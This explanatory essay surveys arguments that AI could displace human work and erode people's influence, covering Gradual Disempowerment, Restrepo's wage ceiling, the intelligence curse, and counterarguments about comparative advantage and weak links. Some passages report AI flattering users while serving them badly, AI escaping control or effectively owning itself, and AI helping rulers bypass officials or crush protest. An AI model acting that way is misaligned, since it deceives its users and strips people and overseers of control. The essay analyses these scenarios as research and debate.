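# Economic displacement by AI as a path to human marginalisation, and how it compares with other harms

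## What economic irrelevance and marginalisation mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do most work better and more cheaply than people do. Some writers expect that people whom no employer needs would then lose their income and, as a result, their say in how society runs. Fears for jobs go back at least to the English textile workers who wrecked knitting machines in the early nineteenth century, but these recent writers focus on how lost work could lead to lost influence.

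*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is named for the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation. Its economic argument has three steps: AI replaces most human work, people lose the income they earned by working, and people without that income lose influence over the economy and the state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues write that if AI labour replaces human labour, money will "by default" stop flowing mainly to workers. The qualification matters because each step can fail separately. AI may be able to do a job but cost more than the person doing it, and so not replace them. Machines may take over most of today's tasks while people move to other tasks and earn as much as before. Or people may lose their wages but keep their influence because they own shares in the machines, draw a pension from taxes on them, and still vote.

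In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the blogger jesswhittles lists what would have to happen for job displacement to lead to human marginalisation. AI systems must do most cognitive tasks better than people, firms must actually automate a large majority of valuable work, and people must fail to keep high-level control over the AI systems in the economy. The blogger considers these assumptions debatable but reasonable, and adds that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether they work or not, would give people without jobs something to live on but leave open how they could hold any power.

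### Wages, labour share and irrelevance

Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks that people did before. Labour demand is how much human work employers want to buy at a given wage, and it depends on what an extra hour of work brings in. Suppose a bakery hires a fourth baker, who adds ten loaves an hour, each worth $2 after the cost of flour and fuel. The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more hour of work, which here is ten loaves, or $20. The bakery gains by hiring this baker at any wage below $20 an hour, and if many bakeries compete for bakers, the wage settles near $20. A fifth baker, who has to wait for the same oven, might add only six loaves an hour, so the bakery would pay at most $12 an hour.

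If a machine can do an hour of the baker's work for $8, no bakery will pay a person more than $8 for it, even if the baker is as skilful as before and the bread sells at the same price. *We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Restrepo (2025), generalises this ceiling to an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do, but Restrepo also includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines. In the long run of his model, the wage for a skill cannot exceed A × CEU, where A is the output the economy gets from one more unit of computation and CEU ("compute-equivalent units") is the amount of computation needed to replicate the most demanding task the skill covers. Computation stays scarce in the model, so the ceiling stays above zero and a person whose work saves some computation still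 earns a wage.

Output per worker, the usual official measure of productivity, is a poor guide to whether workers are becoming economically irrelevant. The economist Wassily Leontief showed why in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), using the example of telephone exchanges. A million long-distance calls had once needed several thousand switchboard operators, he wrote, but by then needed only a few dozen. Calls per operator rose as demand for operators fell, and would become infinite when the last operator left.

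The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for their work. In the United States it has stayed at around 60% for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Wages and the labour share can move in opposite directions. If an economy produces 100 and pays 60 in wages, its labour share is 60%. If machines then raise output to 1,000 while wages rise to 70, workers earn more, but their share falls to 7%.

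Restrepo derives an extreme version of this pattern. As computing power grows without limit, the labour share in his model falls to zero, yet total wages never drop below their level before AGI. He argues that a representative group of workers could always withdraw into a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. If efficient markets leave them outside such a zone, their work there must be worth at least as much. To show how small the labour share could become, he puts a human brain at 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, multiplies by a population in the billions, and compares the result with a possible long-run total of 10^54 for computers. Present computers, at about 10^21 in his figures, have less than a thousandth of the computing power of all human brains, even on the low estimate. The model describes the labour share in the long run but doesn't predict when it will approach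 zero. That would happen sooner if AI could do the work with much less computation than a brain uses.

Discussions of AI and jobs often conflate the conditions defined here. Economic displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or pay to machines. A person who loses a job this way may find other work at a similar wage, but changing occupation doesn't help if all wages fall. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, warns that if AI labour floods the market, each additional worker would add less to output, and human wages could sink below subsistence even as the economy grows by more than 20% a year.

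Human work is economically irrelevant when it adds almost nothing that machines could not supply more cheaply. This need not involve unemployment or even low pay. In Restrepo's AGI economy, people still have jobs because they work for no more than the equivalent computation would cost, and as a group they earn more than before. But the economy no longer depends on their work. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

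Whether irrelevance would also bring poverty depends largely on resources other than computing power. Restrepo concedes that his floor under wages would not hold if production also needs scarce land or energy, since workers in the zone without AGI would have to compete with the AGI economy for both. He expects AGI to enlarge the supply of these resources, and adds that wages and the returns to the resources would still rise when taken together, though people who own no land may not share in that gain. Kulveit and colleagues give this competition more weight. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share of economic influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

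### Marginalisation

None of these economic terms covers what happens to a person's place among other people, but the debate can draw on political philosophy for that. *Five Faces of Oppression* (Young, 2014), a chapter that dates back to Iris Marion Young's 1990 book, divides oppression into exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence. Exploited people work for the benefit of others, who therefore need them. Young defined marginals as "people the system of labor cannot or will not use". She had in mind the old, the disabled, single mothers, young people who cannot find a first job and laid-off workers who cannot find another. She thought marginalisation was perhaps the most dangerous form of oppression, because it expels a whole category of people from useful participation in social life and so exposes them to severe deprivation and even extermination.

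Welfare payments can relieve the deprivation, but Young argued that they do not cure the other harms of marginalisation. One reason was that, in the welfare states she knew, people who lived on payments came under the often arbitrary and invasive authority of the agencies that paid them. Officials decided what claimants needed, and claimants lost privacy, respect and individual choice that other citizens had. Everyone depends on others at some time, so Young did not object to dependence itself. She argued that dependents should keep their rights and their part in decisions.

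Iris Marion Young also argued that marginalisation would still be unjust if everyone had a decent income from institutions that respected their dignity, because "uselessness, boredom, and lack of self-respect" would remain. Most of the activities that a society recognises as productive take place in organised cooperation, and people shut out of it have no setting in which to use their abilities and have others acknowledge them. She observed that many old people live comfortably but remain marginal. She wanted a right to participate, with public works or self-employed collectives that organise useful activity outside the wage system.

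How far this argument applies to a world with AGI depends on whether recognition has to come through production. Young wrote about minorities whom a working majority excluded. If almost nobody's work were needed, being jobless might carry less stigma, and people might find recognition elsewhere. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues roughly this, claiming that care, friendship, parenting, citizenship and art can keep their value when they are unpaid, and even when machines imitate some of their results. This addresses the charge of uselessness better than the loss of rights, because a parent whose work at home everyone admires may still have no influence over the agency that pays the rent.

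### Wiener, Leontief and Harari

In *Cybernetics* (1948), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described how machines could make people economically irrelevant. He compared automatic machines to slaves and argued that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept the conditions of slave labour. No labourer with a pick and shovel can live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel, and he expected computing machines to undercut routine mental work in the same way. Skilled scientists and administrators might still find work, but the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

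Wiener thus added a minimum living wage to the wage limit in the bakery example. The $8 machine ruins the baker only if nobody can live on $8 an hour. His remedy was a society based on values other than buying and selling. He took his warning to American trade union officials, whom he found sympathetic but unprepared to consider questions beyond wages and shop conditions. In a passage from his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, reproduced on the blog Rough Type, he predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like a joke, but this did not happen in the following decades.

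Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, compared workers with horses. In a 1983 chapter that the website Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted, he argued that a farmer could delay buying a tractor by feeding his horses fewer oats, but only for a while, because tractors keep improving and rations can be cut only so far. Wage cuts would delay the replacement of workers in the same way. He thought the market, left to itself, would deal with surplus workers as efficiently as it had dealt with surplus horses, but that Congress could have kept all 20 million horses at pasture if they had been voters. He therefore expected work and wages to shrink, but did not think political influence had to shrink too. In 1979 he had written that people "can reason, and in our democratic society they can vote", and he wanted them to vote for shorter hours and for income from outside the labour market.

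Without such policies, Leontief wrote in 1982, everyone would "starve in Paradise", surrounded by goods that nobody had the wages to buy. He also described a prosperous Iowa farm family that had made the transition painlessly. The family had once worked 75 or 80 hours a week with horses. Fifty years later machines did most of the work, and the family lived far better because it owned them. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), which quotes both passages, points out that this example omits the farmers who left. Agriculture's share of American workers fell from 25–30% to 2–3% over those fifty years, so about nine in ten of the family's neighbours had left farming. The same article finds that Leontief's forecast of ever-rising unemployment was wrong. The American rate was above 10% when he wrote and later fell to 5.5% or lower in several periods, although inequality did grow.

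Leontief was more optimistic about idleness than Young. He noted that the upper classes of Victorian England had not worked for a living and did not seem demoralised by it. Some hunted, some went into politics, and others wrote great poetry. But those families owned land and helped to govern the country, so the example suggests that people can do without jobs when they already have property and power, which most workers lack.

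The idea's best-known name comes from *The rise of the useless class* (Harari, 2017), an extract from the historian Yuval Noah Harari's book *Homo Deus*. Harari predicted a mass of people without economic, political or even artistic value, who would be unemployable as well as unemployed. He thought it would probably be feasible to feed them, but worried that wealth and power would collect in the hands of the few who own the algorithms, or that algorithms might come to own property themselves, as corporations already do in law. He reasoned that organisms are algorithms, so machines could in principle do anything organisms do, and that a machine needs to match only the narrow range of human abilities that a given job uses. This supports the view that machines could do the work, but it does not settle whether they would do it more cheaply than people, which is what wages depend on.

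### Procedural failure

Other writers on AI are less concerned with who has work than with how people gain and use power. They put procedural failure first, meaning a fault in how someone gains power or makes a decision, such as missing authority, reasons, notice, appeal or accountability, whatever the result. For example, a man applies for housing benefit with savings above the legal limit, and the agency correctly refuses him. The computer-generated letter gives no reasons and offers no appeal. The man loses no money he was entitled to, but he has no way to check whether the agency counted his savings properly. Neither does the next applicant, who receives an identical letter after the program gets their savings wrong.

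The reverse can also happen. A parliament may debate the same benefit in public, halve it by a lawful vote, and give every claimant notice, reasons and a right of appeal. The claimants are then poorer even though the procedure had no fault. Economic displacement can also occur without any such fault. Thousands of firms may each lawfully buy a cheaper accounting service, and no official will have owed a hearing to the accountants who lose their living.

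Procedural failure takes two forms in this debate. One is an unaccountable decision about an individual, as in the housing case, where the agency has lawful authority but exercises it badly. The other is power gained by unlawful or unfair means. A president who stays in office after his term ends, and uses AI systems to run the ministries because officials refuse to help him, lacks legitimacy even if his decisions are sensible and there is full employment. Legitimacy is the standing that gives a decision-maker the right to decide and gives others reason to accept the decision.

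Economic displacement can still make procedural failure more common. Young's claimants were subject to arbitrary officials because they had no other income. A country that replaced most wages with state payments would put most of its citizens in the same position. An error in the payment program, or a ruler who used it to punish opponents, would then harm people who had no wages to fall back on.

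## The argument that people who are not needed lose their power

Most rich democracies treat their citizens fairly well, and Kulveit and colleagues think this is largely because states and firms cannot function without people's work. They argue that if AI did that work, states and firms would have less reason to give people what they want, and people would have fewer ways to insist on it.

### Why institutions serve people

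AI researchers call a system aligned if it does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to economies, states and cultures, without implying that an aligned society is just. They describe two kinds of pressure that keep a society aligned. Explicit pressure comes from deliberate acts such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or donating to a cause. Implicit pressure comes from the dependence of firms and governments on human work, and it operates even when nobody is trying to influence anything.

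Their example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, logistics workers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, because customers have money to spend, which they earn mainly from their own work. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of American output, so most of the economy is geared to what people want to buy. Customers influence what cafés sell through their ordinary purchases, even if they never join a boycott.

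Explicit pressure often relies on the same dependence. A strike works because the employer cannot run the business without the strikers, and a boycott works only if the boycotters had money to spend. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and run the courts. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to consider that the soldiers come from the same population and may refuse. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that a democratic government's need for willing workers, taxpayers and officials may restrain it more than elections do, although elections are the most visible restraint.

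David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and co-author of the paper, put the point more strongly in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026). "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He thinks Western states have treated people well for the past 200 or 300 years because freedom, private property and self-determination made countries grow fastest.

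Earlier machines still needed people to direct them. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody had to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI both to do the work and to decide what work to do, so displaced workers could no longer count on moving up to directing the machine.

### What would push firms to replace people

Kulveit and colleagues name four pressures that would lead a firm's owners to choose AI even if they preferred to keep human staff. Competition is the most direct. A firm that insists on human approval for every investment or order will lose to a rival whose AI decides faster and better, so firms would hand over decisions as well as tasks. AI also scales more easily than a workforce. An engineer takes years to train, but a firm can run another copy of an AI system for the price of the computing power, at any hour and in any country.

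Gaps in regulation and taxation could give firms a further reason to choose AI over people. Employers of people must observe minimum wages and safety standards and pay social contributions, while users of AI faced few equivalent costs when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025. Suppose a clerk earns $24 an hour and payroll taxes add $6, while an AI service does the same work for $27. The clerk costs less before tax, but the firm saves $3 an hour by choosing the AI. This is the easiest of the four pressures to remove, since a legislature could tax both kinds of work at the same rate.

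The remaining pressure, anticipatory disinvestment, can start before AI is able to do the job. If students expect AI to translate documents in ten years, fewer will train as translators, and firms will spend less on training the ones they have. The resulting shortage of good translators makes AI more attractive, even if the expectation was premature.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) give a scenario for how such pressures might affect a large office-based company. They assume that in 2030 an AI system can do any task 20% faster and 10% better than a junior employee for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Most companies would at first stop recruiting without sacking anyone, and the lowest layer would empty as people were promoted or left. Later systems would do the work of the next layer up, and a recession or a bad quarter would prompt layoffs. Eventually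 only the top executives would remain, and some boards might replace them too. They call this last stage their most speculative. They also expect regulation, unions, sceptical managers and jobs that depend on prestige or personal contact to slow the process.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) uses a formal model to show that competition could produce either a slow decline or a sudden one. If firms use both people and machines, and the best mix shifts smoothly as AI improves, employment and the human share of each firm also change smoothly. But if the economy has already split into human-only and machine-only firms, a small improvement in AI can make machine production cheaper than human production and wipe out the human-only firms all at once. That would leave people little time to organise a political response.

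People could also lose influence while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. Such teams may outcompete unaided workers by being more efficient, even if their output fits human values less well. The economy could then drift away from what people want while employment stayed high.

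Many economists reply that there is always more useful work to do. Duvenaud accepts that comparative advantage, which favours whichever producer gives up least to make something, would in principle leave people some work at some wage. But he told 80,000 Hours that the trouble of employing people might outweigh what they produce. He said that employers would not want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and that a hospital would look irresponsible if it let a human surgeon operate when a machine was safer.

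### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People may still be rich if firms replace most workers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a relative disempowerment in which people live on capital income, state transfers or a basic income, while AI systems make more of the decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers and recommend more of what households buy. Few people might notice their loss of influence, because official statistics would show rapid growth. Eventually, almost all economic activity could go into building computers and running calculations that have nothing to do with human wants.

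How far that would go depends on who directs the machines. If a thousand billionaires own them, the economy still serves human wants, but only theirs. It would serve no human purpose only if AI systems controlled spending in their own right. Kulveit and colleagues say little about how this would happen, beyond suggesting that AI work may be too fast and complex for people to oversee and that some AI systems may effectively own themselves.

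Absolute disempowerment could follow even if incomes rose, because the prices of land and energy might rise faster. Suppose a family has an income of $60,000 a year and spends $12,000 of it on the land and energy that go into its home and food. Its income then triples to $180,000, but demand from data centres and robot factories raises the cost of the same land and energy twentyfold, to $240,000. The family can no longer afford its home and food. Entertainment might cost almost nothing at the same time, because machine thinking would be cheap.

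Kulveit and colleagues add that firms may stop maintaining supply chains for goods that only people need once human customers provide little of their revenue. They also suggest that financial markets may move too fast for people to take part. They compare humans in this position to cattle on an industrial farm.

Duvenaud expects a long comfortable period before this happens. Goods and services would get cheaper, and people might live in luxury apartments while the machine economy grew around them. People would be squeezed after the economy had doubled many times, when land or energy became scarce again.

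Rising land prices would hurt tenants first but benefit landowners, so the argument must also explain why owners would lose their land. Duvenaud suggested property taxes, which already push some older people out of large houses. He also imagined that moral opinion could shift until an acre for a few human families looked "criminally decadent", because the same resources could support millions of digital minds. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that people would surely have negotiated a reserve by then, and that the Earth is a negligible part of the resources available in space. Duvenaud asked who could sign such a deal. He compared humans to monkeys beside a growing city, who are safe if a single government protects their forest but in danger if each new household can decide to take a little more of it. He conceded that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep a small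 share of the wealth forever.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that those with power spend money on ordinary people because ordinary people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten a ruler's hold on power through votes or revolt. A state that lives on taxes earns more when its citizens are more productive, so it builds schools, roads and courts and protects property. Educated citizens with secure rights can then demand more. Companies also spend money on workers they need. Technology firms in Silicon Valley have offered programmers stock options, free meals and laundry service because rival firms wanted the same people.

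A rentier state, which gets its revenue from resources rather than from taxing its people's work, has less incentive to invest in its people, although such states vary widely, from Equatorial Guinea to Norway. Drago and Laine expect AI to put other states in the same position. They call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that economists have found in many countries rich in oil or minerals. States would get their revenue from AI companies, companies would get their profits from AI, and neither would recoup what it spent on educating or employing people. Drago and Laine suggest tracking where states get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

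Drago and Laine think AI would have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, so a prudent ruler has reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials. AI keeps improving and could replace those soldiers and officials too. They also think jobs that customers want a human to do would offer little protection. Parents may prefer human teachers, but a state that gains nothing from educated workers has no economic reason to fund the schools. Firms would not need ordinary customers either, since they could sell to one another, to governments and to a few very rich people.

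The essays argue that unusually talented people would also lose power. Investors now depend on founders and researchers whom they cannot easily identify, copy or buy. With AI, a company could make as many copies of its best researcher as it could pay for the chips to run. Money would then buy results directly, and people who start without it would lose the main way outsiders have gained power. Without deliberate intervention, the best outcome Drago and Laine foresee is a society like a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but a person's influence depends on what their family owned or did before AGI.

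A government that wanted to resist might put itself at a disadvantage against rival states. Drago and Laine take this point from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), in which MacInnes and colleagues model states as choosing only among forms of society that can survive against rivals. A new technology can make kinder societies possible and still lower welfare, if the most competitive society it permits is a harsh one. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron could arm much of the population, and power and wealth then spread more widely. By the same logic, a state that taxed AI heavily to pay a basic income could fall behind one that spent the money on more AI.

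*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) concludes that governments should pass taxes on AI now, while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. But it overstates the precedent of oil states. It lists Oman among those where most people live in abject poverty, whereas Drago and Laine cite research describing a rapid expansion of Omani public services.

People who lost their jobs would no longer bring in taxes and profits, but job loss alone would not stop them from voting or rebelling. Drago and Laine therefore assume that states could also use AI to detect threats early and autonomous drones to defeat an uprising, so their economic argument relies on a military one. They also think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. A country that automated its offices but kept a human army and free elections would face a weaker version of the problem.

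### How economy, state and culture could reinforce each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and public opinion can influence one another in harmful ways as easily as in helpful ones, so we can't rely on the state to correct a failing economy or on public opinion to correct a failing state. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same on a larger scale. Favourable laws and attitudes would let them replace more workers, and the profits would pay for more lobbying.

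Attempts to solve the problem can also move it elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state taxes AI companies to support everyone. People still have an income, but they depend on the state for it, and the state no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the state would gain economic leverage over its citizens. Duvenaud adds that citizens with no other way to get richer might become full-time activists for bigger payments to their own group, which would make politics unstable and give governments a motive to limit citizens' influence.

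Many proposed remedies nevertheless rely on the state. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes a kind of company called an A-corp to make AI agents legally accountable. In response to the objection that A-corps would hasten disempowerment, it argues that AI will become more important in the economy anyway and that the safeguards against most kinds of disempowerment will have to be political. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path in which general AI displaces labour and people cannot afford to survive. Because people may welcome general AI for its benefits, much of the protection in this account comes later, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. Both approaches would increase reliance on the state, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to become less responsive.

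Culture is part of the loop because ideas have so far needed people to hold and spread them. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems could write and spread ideas without suffering the consequences, so harmful ideas could persist. The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became famous in early 2023. Posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later AI models, some of which readily imitate it. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the harm has been small. People also did much of the spreading, so the case does not show that machines could sustain a culture against human wishes.

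The same connections could work in people's favour. Workers who fear for their jobs can elect a government that taxes AI, and public disgust can force a company to change course. Kulveit and colleagues describe such influences, including regulation and reform under public pressure. Their paper makes a downward spiral plausible, but it does not measure the opposing influences or show which would be stronger.

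### Why aligned AI might not be enough

Much AI safety research aims to make each system do what its developer or owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if this succeeded, because every system might serve its owner's aims while the combined result served nobody. Duvenaud gives the example of online video. Viewers regret the time they spend on clickbait, and the people who make it know it is poor, but anyone who switches to long educational videos loses viewers. Giving every video maker a faithful AI would not change this, because clickbait would still attract more viewers.

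AI advisers could warn people about such traps, and Duvenaud regards this as the biggest reason for hope. But people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they have before world wars. He also doubts that governments would let citizens have an AI willing to help them organise a really effective protest.

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) accepts that most people could lose influence in this way but questions whether everyone would. Davidson thinks a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. With truthful AI advisers, they would see that they were about to lose power, and they are few enough to reach an agreement to prevent it. If they lose control anyway, their AI was probably not aligned, and if they keep it, a few humans hold the power. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less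 likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Jan Kulveit replied that leaders often serve their institutions more than they control them, and that the institutions' AI systems would do the same. If the American government's AI served the state as a whole, officials would end up approving decisions they had no real part in. If it served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects the state and its citizens to resist. Davidson asked why officials would not notice and change the AI's goals, and why an AI faithful to the state would neglect the state's duty to protect its people. Kulveit's two options also leave out an AI that answers to the president, the legislature and the courts, each within its legal powers, as human officials already do.

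The right remedy depends on whether a few dozen leaders remain in charge or nobody does, though the difference may matter little to an accountant who has lost her job and her influence. Limits on leaders' power would help in Davidson's case, whereas Kulveit's would require changing the incentives that leaders themselves face.

Davidson also tried to build a convincing version of the argument himself. In his scenario, about 20 AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and customers prefer AI that flatters them. Companies that sell truthful AI lose business, and people gradually hand their influence to systems that do not seek power but serve them badly. He found the scenario coherent but still thought such a drastic outcome unlikely.

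### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that AI will keep improving until it can replace nearly everyone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress. If progress stopped while a tenth of essential tasks still needed people, the workers doing those tasks could strike and would have considerable power, though everyone else might have little.

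Experts could agree that AI will automate nearly all jobs and still disagree about whether people would lose power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into doctrines. It places the gradual handover of control in an "extinction doctrine", whose supporters expect superintelligent AI to escape human control. Supporters of a "replacement doctrine" may expect just as many jobs to disappear but think people will remain in the economy as owners and consumers.

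The historical claim that institutions serve people because they need people's work is only partly true. Slave owners depended almost entirely on slaves' labour and treated them with great cruelty, so being needed is little guarantee of good treatment. Duvenaud makes the narrower and more plausible claim that people gained rights when educated, free workers became more productive than coerced ones. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. That sequence fits their theory, but other causes, such as rising wealth, could also explain it.

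Motives other than the need for workers may explain even the classic examples. Kulveit and colleagues present public schooling as a response to the state's dependence on its citizens. One work they cite for this, political scientist Agustina Paglayan's *Education or Indoctrination?*, concerns the violent origins of public school systems, which suggests that rulers also wanted obedience. Drago and Laine list three reasons why states came to care more about people: the moral and political ideas of the Enlightenment, greater wealth and better technology, and the incentive to have productive citizens. AI would weaken the incentive, but they expect it to add to wealth and technology, and they are unsure how it would affect the moral ideas. Their case depends on incentives outweighing the other two in the long run, which they support with selected historical comparisons. They acknowledge that cultures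 and institutions are very slow to change and that an incentive does not guarantee an outcome.

The claim that the loss would be permanent needs separate support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents effective human influence as a number between 0 and 1, and stresses that a low value at one moment is not enough for permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have permanently lost every realistic means of recovering their influence. Davidson thinks the process would be slow enough to give people time to understand it and respond. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the process would itself weaken people's ability to respond, as workers lost the power to strike and governments gained the power to prevent protest. If a government closed its schools because it no longer needed educated workers, voters who could still remove it from office could get them reopened a few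 years later. But if machines had replaced the police and army, and whoever controlled the machines ignored the vote, voters would have no obvious way to get the schools back.

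## The argument that human work will keep its value

Many economists expect people to keep finding paid work even if machines outperform them at every task. The economist Daniel Susskind gives three reasons, which he calls limits on automation. Machines may be more valuable in some tasks than in others, so it would make economic sense to leave the rest to people. Customers may prefer some goods and services to come from a human being. And people may believe that a human morally must take responsibility for certain decisions, such as sending someone to prison. Susskind thinks these limits are real but finds a weakness in each.

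### Work that people want a human to do

Susskind's best evidence about preferences comes from chess. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who then hoped that a human and a machine together would outplay a machine alone. Such teams did for a while, but by 2017 the program AlphaZero was so strong that a human partner probably added nothing. Human chess has nevertheless become more popular than it had been for decades, so spectators evidently care who is playing as well as how good the moves are. Susskind expects similar preferences to protect some sport, art and hand-made furniture. They may also protect some kinds of care, because a dying patient may want company from someone who can feel for them, which he thinks a machine could not do unless it were conscious.

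He also warns against confusing a service with the traditional way of providing it. Many shoppers and taxpayers have switched from friendly cashiers and accountants to automated checkouts and online tax programs, because they mainly wanted to pay for their shopping or file a return. Restrepo takes this reasoning further by imagining an AI therapist that never tires, is available at any hour and knows the patient perfectly. He doubts that many people would insist on a human instead. In his model, enough computation can make up for any missing human touch. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object in *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's paper, that computation could hardly replace athletes, because spectators pay to see human struggle and achievement. Their objection seems right for football, but Restrepo's view seems right for the treatment of a sick child, whose parents want a cure above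 all.

Even a lasting preference for human work may not support many jobs, since millions of people can watch the same two chess players. Tastes can also change. Susskind suggests that listeners may one day admire a piece of music because a machine composed it.

The moral limit is firmer for people who think it matters in itself that a human makes the decision. Some hold that only a human can bear responsibility for a prison sentence, and others that a judge and a defendant owe each other something as fellow human beings. But many arguments for human judges are about results, such as the claim that a person can explain the decision better. Susskind points out that this argument would favour machines if they could give better explanations.

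### Comparative advantage and a living wage

Susskind illustrates comparative advantage by imagining that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still leave the knitting to others, because each hour of knitting would cost him an hour of a footballer's pay.

The same reasoning applies to a machine that can cook 50 meals or translate 100 pages in an hour, and a person who can cook 5 meals or translate one page. For each meal cooked, the machine gives up two pages of translation, while the person gives up only a fifth of a page. The person should therefore cook and the machine should translate, although the machine is better at both. If a translated page sells for $1, an hour of the machine's time costs $100. A meal cooked by the machine then costs $2, so a restaurant would pay up to $10 an hour for a person who cooks five meals in that time.

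Now suppose firms build so many machines that a translated page sells for half a cent. An hour of machine time then costs 50 cents, a machine-cooked meal costs one cent, and a person can earn at most five cents an hour. The person still gives up a fifth of a page for each meal and earns ten times as much from cooking as from translating. Their comparative advantage is unchanged, but their highest possible wage has fallen by 99.5%.

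Whether anyone could live on five cents an hour depends on what else they have to buy. If cooking were the whole cost of a meal, five cents would buy five meals, as many as $10 bought before. But if each meal also needs 50 cents of ingredients because farmland is scarce, it costs 51 cents, and the cook must work for more than ten hours to buy one. Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade between people and machines will benefit both sides, but not that people will earn a living wage. Matthew Barnett makes the same objection in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), an article for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, where he notes that there is always a job for somebody willing to work for next to nothing.

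The cost of machine work can fall quickly. *Economic impact of AI*, a page collecting Epoch AI's research, gives a September 2026 estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the cost of a machine hour would fall from $100 to $0.50 in about two years. A cooking robot would probably get cheaper more slowly because it also needs motors, metal and electricity. Translators therefore have more reason than cooks to worry about the next few years.

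### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones argues that the tasks machines do worst, which he calls weak links, will hold back the whole economy. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold, and the quality of every other part made no difference. Office work has weak links too. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as a person could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate.

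Jones uses software to show how much this could matter. Americans spend about 2% of national income on software, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of his essay, also gives his illustrative figure of a 19% rise in output if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs.

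Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put the idea into an equation. Output is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Yᵢ is the quantity of task i, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. They set σ below one, which makes the tasks complements: the economy needs some of each, and more of one makes the others more valuable. With just two tasks and σ at one half, the equation becomes

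Y = 1/(1/M + 1/L),

where M is the task machines do and L is the task people do. One unit of each gives an output of 0.5. Nine units of machine work raise output to 0.9, but even unlimited machine work cannot raise it above 1 while there is only one unit of human work.

This is good for workers. Their wage equals the marginal product of labour, which here is (M/(M + L))². As machine work grows from one unit to nine, the wage rises from 0.25 to 0.81 and the labour share rises from 50% to 90%. As machine work grows without limit, the wage approaches 1 and the labour share approaches 100%.

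The result is the opposite if machines can do the human task as well, because people and machines are then substitutes. Let a machine produce m units an hour and a person h units, so that output is

Y = mM + hL,

with M and L now standing for hours of work. If a machine hour costs r and a person earns w, one unit costs r/m from the machine and w/h from the person. A firm will hire the person only if w/h is no higher than r/m, so the wage can't exceed r × h/m. In the restaurant, h/m is 5/50, and the ceiling is a tenth of the price of a machine hour. As that price falls, the ceiling falls with it, and the additional machines do nothing to make the cook more productive.

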